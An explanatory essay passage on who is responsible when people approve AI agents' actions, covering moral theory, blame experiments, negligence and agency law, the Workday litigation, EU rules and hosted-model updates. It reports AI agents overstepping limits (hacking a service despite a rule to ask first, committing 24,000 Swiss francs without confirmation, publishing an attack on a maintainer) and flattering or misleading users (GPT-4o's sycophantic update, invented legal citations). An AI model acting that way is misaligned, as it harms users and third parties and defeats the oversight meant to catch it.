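Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with what a system needs for anyone to be in control of it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where some critics want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with that requirement because someone who planned an operation carefully can be in control of it from a distance, while the person who presses the button may not be. They propose two necessary conditions for control instead.

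One condition is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. Their example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on pictures of wolves in snow but would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The refund agent that matched customers by surname has the same defect, and nobody would notice until two customers shared a surname.

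The other condition reuses the idea of tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. They write that this condition fails, creating a "responsibility gap", when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will handle them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

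The laptop refund went wrong in much this way if the integrator assumed that clerks would catch any mix-up and the clerk assumed that the screen showed enough. The integrator is still to blame for keeping quiet about the defect, so it makes more sense to say that nobody had proper control of the refund than that nobody is responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow this reading, since they want tracing both to identify someone afterwards and to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm.

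Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, worries about whose reasons the system should track. Everybody has a reason to want refunds to reach the right customer. An agent that responds to that reason is not following any particular person, so tracking alone cannot identify who is responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that many reasons belong to roles, as when the head of refunds has a duty to protect customers' money that a passer-by does not have. They accept that this limits the theory to systems with someone in such a role. In the refund example, several people have such roles, which creates a further problem.

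### When many people contributed

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the group as a whole. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to judge each person by what they caused and what they chose.

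The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits it for machine learning. In 1996 she also listed three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. All four could appear in one dispute over a refund. The clerk might blame the agent, the integrator might say all software has bugs, the vendor might point to a disclaimer, and the retailer might say it relied on all of them.

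Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility in the laptop case looks fragmented. The integrator is responsible for the missing first names, and the retailer for a queue that left no time to open the order. The customer may feel that nobody is taking responsibility for the whole, even though the integrator and the retailer are each responsible for part of it.

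Judging people one at a time can still leave nobody to blame. Imagine that the screen's designer had copied a standard template, the manager had based the queue on last year's figures, and the clerk had read everything on the screen. Each has a reasonable excuse, and the customer is still €900 short. In a later essay, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson suggests naming overseers in advance who must monitor how the organisation works and change it when necessary. They would be responsible for the structure, even if nobody who worked within it did anything wrong.

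### Answering for harm without being at fault

Baum and colleagues go further and argue that with AI agents the danger is too many responsible people, not too few. Their September 2026 account first questions approval itself, using the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved each action, she would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. She could also miss a problem that shows up only across many actions. Over a week, the agent declines a number of meetings, each for a good reason, but most of them are with students who need supervision. Someone reviewing the declines one at a time would have approved them all.

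They therefore want the person in charge to do most of her work before and after the agent acts. Beforehand she writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she reviews what it did, looks for patterns and revises the instructions. Her approval is needed only when the agent has to ask.

If harm still occurs, the leader has to answer for it even if she did everything properly. Maximilian Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A student who lost supervision may demand an explanation, and the leader must give one. She might show that the decision was right, or admit that it was wrong but explain why she could not have known. She can be blamed only if she can do neither.

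The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that nobody can be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come before the harm. The leader could not have stopped an unforeseeable mistake as it happened, but she could have taken precautions against that type of mistake when she wrote the instructions, so the student is entitled to an answer.

On this account, several people can be fully answerable for the same harm, so more responsibility for the vendor does not mean less for the deployer. Deciding who should answer first is, on the same view, a manageable administrative problem. That may be too optimistic, because a customer who demands answers from the retailer, the integrator and the vendor could find that each points to another company.

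It is also doubtful that this closes the gap Matthias described. He used "responsible" both for someone who should be able to explain their action and for someone who deserves resentment or praise. Strict answerability guarantees an explanation, but there may still be nobody who deserves resentment. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation, too, is a separate question, and they warn of the risk of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation writes instructions and holds inspections purely for show.

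The account is most useful to the refund clerk for where it places the duty to answer. The clerk did not write the agent's instructions or set its limits, and cannot revise them. The person who can is probably the head of refunds. But the account covers only one person supervising agents, not several people sharing the supervision or an institution acting as supervisor. A retailer is an institution in which several people share the supervision, so applying the account to it takes an extra step that has not yet been worked out.

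### What naming an approver achieves

When an organisation gives a clerk the job of approving an AI agent's proposals, the clerk, unlike a colleague without that job, has a duty to read them and refuse those that look wrong. Being given the job may also improve the clerk's checking, because the strength of automation bias seems to depend partly on how accountable people feel.

Appointing the clerk does not give the clerk control or knowledge. A clerk whose job description says "responsible for the accuracy of refunds" still cannot see a first name that the screen hides. The retailer can require the clerk to explain each approval and can discipline the clerk for carelessness, but blame for an error that the clerk had no means of finding stays with those who could have found it. Unlike Thompson's overseers, who have the power to change the structure they answer for, the clerk would be answering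 for a structure that other people designed.

The retailer also takes on duties to the clerk when it appoints them. Baum and colleagues say that a deployer must choose a competent overseer and that a provider must supply a system that someone can oversee. They treat the overseer's time as a requirement that the organisation may not cut to save money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add training in what the system can and cannot do, and evidence that people can do what the role demands. The retailer should therefore test how many wrong refunds a clerk catches at 300 a day before deciding that 300 is reasonable. It should also tell the clerk about any defect it learns of, and let them refuse or take longer without a penalty.

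If something goes wrong, the retailer owes the clerk a fair account of the conditions under which the clerk approved the action. A log that stored the screen as the clerk saw it and the number of proposals still waiting would make it much harder to blame the clerk for a decision nobody could have made well.

Some employers will say that clerks accept responsibility along with their wages. This is reasonable for risks the clerk understood and could do something about, but not for the surname problem, because nobody can agree to answer for a defect that another company is keeping from them.

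### How people assign blame in experiments

Juries, managers and newspaper readers may not apply the philosophers' conditions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people judge a human and an AI that cause harm together. Participants from the UK and the US read a short story in which someone loses money because of hacked bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the harm, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the harm.

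In the first experiment, 50 participants rated blame in a case where a user asked an AI to make money and the AI decided to do it by hacking. On average, they gave the AI 78 and the user 45. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hacking, the user's blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, the ratings were almost the same as when it chose only the method.

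The researchers then swapped the roles, so that in some stories the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. People blamed a human considerably more than an AI for the same conduct.

| Conduct in the story | Average blame if a human did it | Average blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only for money; the other party chose to hack | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack after a request for money | 94 | 74 |
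| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |

These judgements partly match the philosophers' views. People gave most blame to whoever had knowingly chosen the hacking, even if that party was further from the harm. A fourth experiment added the AI's developer, and participants judged a developer who had ignored worrying test results much like one who had never run the tests. Tracing can explain this, since a developer who skips the tests is to blame for not knowing.

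The participants departed from the philosophers' conditions in other ways. They gave the AI a great deal of blame, although on the account by Porter and colleagues an AI system cannot deserve any. They gave the user about 50 points for an innocent request. They also treated responsibility rather like a fixed total to be divided, a view that Baum and colleagues reject. Adding the developer to the story in which the AI chose to hack lowered the user's ratings, even though this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings hardly changed. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28 although the user had done nothing different. Describing the software in more detail might therefore reduce the blame an approver receives.

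None of the stories has an approval step, so we can only guess how they apply to approvers. People would probably judge an approver who saw "hack these accounts" on the screen and clicked "approve" more like the user who ordered the hacking than like the one who only asked for money. It is much harder to predict how they would judge an approver who saw a vague description, or who had 300 other proposals to review.

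Earlier research is also mixed. In Carro and Lagnado's summary, Brailsford and colleagues found in 2025 that people tended to hold the AI more responsible than the human in everyday collaboration, and two studies of autonomous vehicles found that people blamed the human less than the system. In a healthcare study, people blamed humans and AI roughly equally. In a farming example, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company that had made the same decision.

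The high blame for AI seems to contradict Elish, who found that the human operator takes most of the blame. The difference may arise because Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what each party had contributed. After a real accident, the operator's part is usually visible at once, while the software's part may take months to establish. If that explains the difference, the refund clerk is most at risk of unfair blame in the first days, when the log records who clicked "approve" and nobody has yet found out why the proposal was wrong.

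## Liability law for an action a human approved

A court hearing a dispute over a bad refund can order each company to hand over its records, so the judge will usually know more than whoever first read the approval log. The judge also has a narrower task, deciding who must pay. No court has yet ruled on the liability of a person who reviews an AI agent's actions, so lawyers reason from older rules. Under most of those rules, the clerk's employer pays for a careless approval and the clerk pays little or nothing.

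### Negligence and shared fault

Someone is negligent if they owed another person a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. These elements vary little between common-law countries, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper published in May 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The paper followed meetings with more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

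An annex to the paper lists mistakes each party might make. A person using an agent might accept its output unchecked or fail to review it at a set point. Either can be an error if they had a duty to check. The refund clerk has that duty, so approving the laptop refund despite two visibly different first names would probably be careless.

In negligence, approval tends to add a person who may be at fault, but even a careless approval rarely excuses the people who acted earlier. A later mistake breaks the chain of causation only if it was so unusual that the earlier party had no reason to expect it, and integrators and retailers both know that reviewers miss some errors.

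Failing to predict exactly what the agent would do is no defence. IMDA's group distinguished foreseeing that harm might happen, foreseeing its type and foreseeing how it would happen, and noted that the law generally does not require the last. A retailer need not have foreseen the surname mix-up if it could foresee that money might go to the wrong customer.

The group had more trouble with a hypothetical case in which a user, Alice, tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. She has also told it to ask before any high-impact action. The service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and exposes other people's data. According to its reasoning log, it would normally have asked her but assumed she was asleep. Some members thought that anyone who uses an agent today should expect surprises, but according to the paper, foreseeability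 will remain a problem unless someone can define the type of harm. Most of the group believed existing law could deal with many cases, though victims would struggle to prove their claims.

Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work (vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*). Approving refunds is the clerk's work, so the retailer is liable if the clerk does it carelessly. The clerk is more likely to lose the job than to pay damages. English law in principle lets an employer recover the money from the employee, but California generally makes employers cover losses that staff incur in doing their jobs, and German courts don't make employees pay for slight negligence.

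If the clerk had a good excuse, the clerk committed no wrong for which the retailer could be liable. The customer would then have to show that the retailer itself was careless, for instance by setting a queue of 300 proposals a day. Either way, the retailer still owes the €900 for the returned laptop, because a contractual debt does not depend on fault.

Courts in many places can divide a loss by percentages of fault. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the fault for a €1,000 loss to the integrator, 30% to the retailer and 10% to the clerk. The retailer bears its own share and the clerk's, €400 in all. Where the law makes defendants jointly liable, the customer can collect the full €1,000 from the retailer, which can then seek €600 from the integrator. If each defendant owes only its own share and the integrator is insolvent, the customer cannot recover the integrator's €600.

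The customer's claim against the integrator or the vendor may never reach that stage. Courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, which is what a misdirected refund causes. IMDA's group saw a similar obstacle in Alice's case, because if the agent's provider owed a duty to everyone the agent might affect, that could amount to a duty to the whole world.

### Whether the reviewer could have caught the error

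American courts often judge reasonable care by the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden, B, was less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a second refund clerk would cost €150 a day, and that 1.2 wrong refunds of €40 each now get through daily. Even if two clerks caught them all, the retailer would save only €48 a day, so under the formula it is not negligent to do without the second clerk. Now suppose the integrator could add first names to the screen for €2,000, and that without them one €900 refund a month goes to the wrong person. Leaving the names out is negligent because the losses come to €10,800 a year, far more than the cost of adding them.

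Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) that the formula fails when reviewers cannot do the task they are given. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, the burden of having a doctor verify its findings approaches infinity. A court might then find that nobody was negligent, or reason backwards from the accident and blame whoever was supposed to be watching.

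Htin would instead have courts ask whether the deployer designed a review that a person could carry out. The deployer would need to show when the system is unsure, train staff on its failures, and build in deliberate delays, such as making a judge write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. A deployer that skipped these steps would be negligent even if a person reviewed the decision. Developers would have to follow a recognised risk-management standard, and after an unexplained harm, a court would presume they were negligent unless they could show they had followed it. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

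The conclusion is more persuasive than the argument for it. The Hand formula applies to each precaution separately, so the fact that a doctor cannot do one task does not show whether the hospital skipped a different, cheap precaution. Htin also asserts, without figures, that developers can make a model understandable for much less than it costs all their customers to check it. But a judge can consider whether review was feasible without a new rule, because that is already part of deciding what a reasonable company would have done. If review was not feasible, the approval should not shift any liability to the clerk and should count against the retailer that relied on it.

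Criminal law protects an operator less than civil law does, because an employer can pay an employee's damages but cannot serve the employee's sentence. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### Agency law and software as an instrument

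In law, an agent is a person or company authorized to act for someone else, called the principal. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense because it is neither a person nor a company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

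*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), by a Canadian technology lawyer, traces the same view through earlier cases. In 1972 a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. A British Columbia judge later quoted Sookman's textbook, which calls an electronic agent a tool of the person employing it. The judge added that automating an action does not avoid liability for it.

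The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets software form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Its definition of an "electronic agent" covers programs that act without human review, so when a retailer's clerk approves an AI agent's offer, a court can apply the ordinary rules for employees. Under those rules, the approval binds the retailer because the clerk has authority to act for it. If the clerk exceeds an internal limit, the retailer may still be bound if the other side reasonably believed the clerk had authority. The clerk does not become a party to the contract.

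Approval can matter more when a case depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which the IMDA paper discusses, a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore led two trading programs to deal at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge and held the trades binding. A dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought of the price. If a B2C2 employee had seen the price and approved the trades, the majority could have considered what that employee knew at the time, and B2C2 might have lost.

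*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot whose answers no human approved. Jake Moffatt booked flights to Toronto after a grandmother's death, relying on the chatbot's statement that customers could apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy page said they could not. Air Canada denied liability for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care over accuracy and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

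The tribunal used the phrase "a separate legal entity" to summarize what Air Canada's argument about the chatbot amounted to, but some later accounts, including The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, present it as the airline's own words. The decision is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how anyone had tested it. Sookman notes a report that the chatbot did not use AI. Still, an employee's approval of the chatbot's answer probably would not have helped the airline, which would then have been responsible for the employee's statement as well.

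### Product liability and professional duty

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. A clerk's approval does not remove the defect, though a user's own carelessness may reduce what the user can recover. The law mainly covers injury and property damage, which is the larger problem for the refund customer. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose companion chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. New EU rules count software as a product if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

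Approval protects a maker most when the approver is a professional. A drug company can often meet its duty to warn patients by properly warning the doctor who prescribes the drug, a rule the Texas Supreme Court applied in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). A company that sells legal or medical AI could similarly argue that it told the lawyer or doctor what to check, and that they were responsible for the rest. Liability would then shift to the professional and, through vicarious liability, to the firm or hospital. The refund clerk has no comparable training, and nobody warned the clerk about surnames.

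*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) shows how little sympathy professionals can expect when they approve AI output without checking it. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline, and it invented court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. The lawyers continued to defend the citations after the other side could not find the cases. The judge fined both men and their firm $5,000 jointly. LoDuca was in effect the approver, and a lawyer's signature on a court filing certifies that someone made a reasonable inquiry. The fine enforced a duty to the court, but did not compensate the client or decide whether OpenAI was liable.

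### Yao's framework

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) tries to sort such cases by how the agent's actions relate to the person's plan. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people acting together, in which each person intends the joint activity, their plans fit together, they respond to each other, they stay committed, and all of them know this. Yao thinks software does not meet these conditions but imitates them well enough for people to trust it as they would a partner. A court can look for where the imitation failed.

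| Type of interaction | Division of labour | Closest existing rule | Who tends to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person directs each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaboration: the agent follows a person's instructions | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
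| Collaboration: a person follows the agent's advice | The agent recommends and the person acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional if the system disclosed its limits; the developer if it hid them |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | "Frolic and detour", then strict product liability | The developer |

Under the contractor test, someone who controls both what a worker does and how they do it is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while someone who orders only a result usually is not. Under the "frolic and detour" rule, an employer is still liable when an employee makes a small detour, such as stopping for coffee on a delivery round, but not when the employee goes off on business of their own, which is a frolic.

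To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the interaction log, which is the timed record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and results:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as ordinary means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, by doing something irreversible, legally consequential, harmful to outsiders or outside the user's usual environment?

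If a chain connects the step to a goal but the agent lacked authority for the step, the contractor test applies. If no chain connects the step to the goal, or the agent adopted a new final aim, the case is drift. A high-risk step creates a duty to ask for confirmation, but the risk does not determine which of these categories the case belongs to.

Yao applies this to an incident that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

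This was not drift, because Heyneman had set a goal and buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way to get into Davos. Only the log could show whether the agent's settings gave it permission. The agent breached the duty to ask by making a large financial commitment without confirmation. Yao would therefore look first to whoever let it negotiate without a spending cap or an approval step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts or make payments.

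If the agent had woken him with a message stating the price and he had clicked "approve", the commitment would have been his. Informed approval shifts liability more under this framework than anywhere else in negligence law. But Yao does not say what happens when somebody clicks by habit, noting only that users may get used to confirmation prompts and that researchers should test this. Since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, courts would need to decide whether "knowingly approved" means that the person read the prompt or only that it appeared.

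In *Mata* the lawyers carried out what the software recommended, so the malpractice rules apply. Yao would ask whether ChatGPT distinguished text it had generated from cases it had retrieved, gave sources, and told users to verify citations. If it presented invented cases as real ones with no warning, its developer might share liability for negligent misrepresentation. If the lawyers ignored a warning, the fault is mainly theirs. Even without a warning, a lawyer can look up a decision in a database within minutes, but Schwartz instead asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real.

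Yao's other two cases involve no approval. In one, based on the Character Technologies lawsuits, a companion chatbot gradually turns a vulnerable user's conversations towards self-harm. No instruction leads to this, so Yao classifies it as drift and holds the developer liable. In the other, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Its operator had told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the site and write a blog, but had not reviewed the post. Yao splits this incident into three stages: lawful delegation, drift when the agent wrote the attack, and a missing approval step when it published.

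### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao derives from these cases a standard of care for developers, which a court could apply by inspecting the system instead of judging each output. The agent must describe its plan and get confirmation before a high-risk action. It must show its sources and its uncertainty when it gives advice that someone may rely on. During long tasks, it must check at intervals that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controls the records must keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls, permissions and approvals.

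Users could still choose to let an agent work unattended. They would bear more of the fault if that choice was informed and specific, but a general setting such as "send replies autonomously" would not cover a defamatory message about a third party.

The refund screen arguably fails the first requirement, since "refund €900 to Smith" does not describe the act well enough when there are two Smiths. The clerk also fits two rows of Yao's table, because the retailer gives the agent a goal and the agent then gives the clerk a recommendation to carry out. If the screen hid what the clerk needed to know, liability would shift back to the company that built the screen, under the malpractice comparison.

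Yao's framework depends on the log, which the company most likely to be sued often controls. Yao proposes that courts hold missing or selective records against that company, as they already do when a party destroys evidence. The framework also relies on US law, and nobody has yet tested it against the outcomes of real cases.

### Contractor or instrument

The comparison with a contractor works less well for deciding whom the victim can sue. If a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, the passer-by can sue the roofer, and the homeowner is usually not liable, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Yao puts the developer or deployer in the roofer's place because they gave the agent its tools and did not limit them. That is a good argument about careless design, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with a contractor.

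The control test also makes a business like the retailer look like an employer rather than a contractor's client, because the retailer has control over the means. It writes the returns policy, sets the maximum refund, chooses the agent's tools and has a clerk approve every payment. Under the contractor analogy, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less, and the approval step would count against the company. Treating software as an instrument avoids this incentive, because the company is liable to outsiders whether or not it supervises the agent.

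The instrument view also has weaknesses. The court in the State Farm case reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers direct, which does not describe an agent that buys a sponsorship overnight. The view can also be harsh on a private user like Heyneman, who had far less control over the agent than an insurer has over its own computer.

The two views are easier to reconcile if they govern different disputes. Between Heyneman and the Davos organisers, it makes sense to start by treating the agent's messages as his, because the organisers could not see his private instructions, but also to ask whether they had good reason to believe he had authorised so large a payment. Between Heyneman and the company that built the agent, Yao's questions about permissions and confirmation are more useful. The retailer would likewise repay its customer first and argue with the integrator afterwards.

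### Mobley v. Workday

A vendor can also use human approval as a defence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him 80 to 100 times. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an "employment agency" under US discrimination law. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she still found it plausible that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling rested partly on a wish to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by a law firm that represents employers.

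Here the company that supplies the software is the agent, and the software is still a tool. A vendor that takes over part of its customer's decision can therefore be liable alongside the customer. Workday denies taking over any part of its customers' decisions. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that Workday designs its tools around human oversight.

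The case has not reached trial. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let most of the amended complaint proceed, including claims under California law by people who live outside the state, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports. The plaintiffs then asked to represent much larger classes, possibly covering millions of people.

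Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court would have to examine its role job by job. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences whether or not an employer had switched on a disputed feature; 112 employers had and nearly 500 had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

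If the judge accepts the job-by-job argument, human approval will have protected Workday without any finding on whether recruiters truly made the decisions. Few rejected applicants could afford to prove on their own how much a recruiter relied on a score.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, enacted by AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". Connecticut's narrower law, SB 5, took effect on 1 October 2026 and stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

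AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. Under the text on FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* page, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". In a Californian version of the laptop case, the integrator could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that the retailer's clerk approved the payment. Losing the first argument may give defendants more reason to blame the approver, although the retailer would usually bear the clerk's share of liability.

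### Laws that require a real human step

Some European rules apply before any harm occurs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard it or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

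Htin criticizes such laws for requiring a human to be present without ensuring that the person is able to provide oversight. This is unfair to Article 26, which covers training and authority, but neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A deployer could give a trained clerk full formal authority and still assign them 300 cases a day.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk list usually includes agents that assess loan applicants, but it does not include ordinary refund agents. If a lender ignored Article 26, that would be useful evidence of negligence in court.

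Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. European data protection authorities say that a company can avoid this rule by having an employee approve each decision only if the review is more than a token gesture and the employee has the authority and competence to change the result.

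The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape the rule on automated decisions because it did not decide on the loan, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

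The judgment concerned two companies, but its reasoning also applies when an employee approves an agent's proposals within one company. If a loan officer accepts nearly everything an agent recommends and has no time to open the files, an applicant can argue that the agent made the decision. A high acceptance rate alone would not prove this. Better evidence would be how long the officer spent on each file, what the screen showed, and whether the officer had ever changed a result.

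## How a hosted model changes without the customer doing anything

When a retailer measures how many errors its clerk catches, the result applies only to the agent as it was that week. After the vendor's overnight update, the clerk faces 12 wrong proposals a day instead of three, even though neither the retailer nor the integrator has changed anything.

### What a vendor can alter

A hosted model is part of a larger system on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can change any part of that system. A router chooses which servers, and sometimes which model, answer a request. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, can block or divert a request. The model reads a system prompt along with the request, and customers often cannot see the standing instructions it contains. A reasoning-effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers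 or calls a tool.

The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate how probable each possible next token is, and the serving software picks one. Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number in that calculation. Using fewer bits makes the model cheaper to run but its probabilities less exact.

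| What changes | What it could do to the refund agent's proposals |
|---|---|
| Weights | The agent believes more customers, or fewer, in every kind of case |
| Numerical precision | Close decisions go the other way |
| Serving software | A small share of proposals contain a wrong order number or amount |
| System prompt | The agent applies the policy differently, or explains itself in fewer words |
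| Safety classifiers | Harmless cases get stuck, such as a refund for a chemical cleaner |
| Routing | A weaker model prepares some proposals under the same agent name |
| Reasoning effort | The agent matches a surname without opening the order |
| Tools | The agent loses access to delivery records and guesses |

The refund agent's integrator writes its system prompt, sets its reasoning effort and connects most of its tools, so only some of these changes would come from the vendor. A vendor that also sells the finished agent controls all of these changes. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current regulation focuses on the model, while many changes happen in the software around it.

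### New weights under an old name

In April 2025 OpenAI retrained the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and made it flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes several changes, each seemingly useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and launched the update anyway.

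OpenAI rolled out the update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. On the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT had the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

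If the same fault occurred in an agent instead of a chatbot like ChatGPT, the approver would receive bad proposals. A refund agent biased toward pleasing customers would accept unconvincing claims from them, and its explanations would probably favor them too. The clerk would have more wrong proposals to catch, each with a more persuasive argument for approval.

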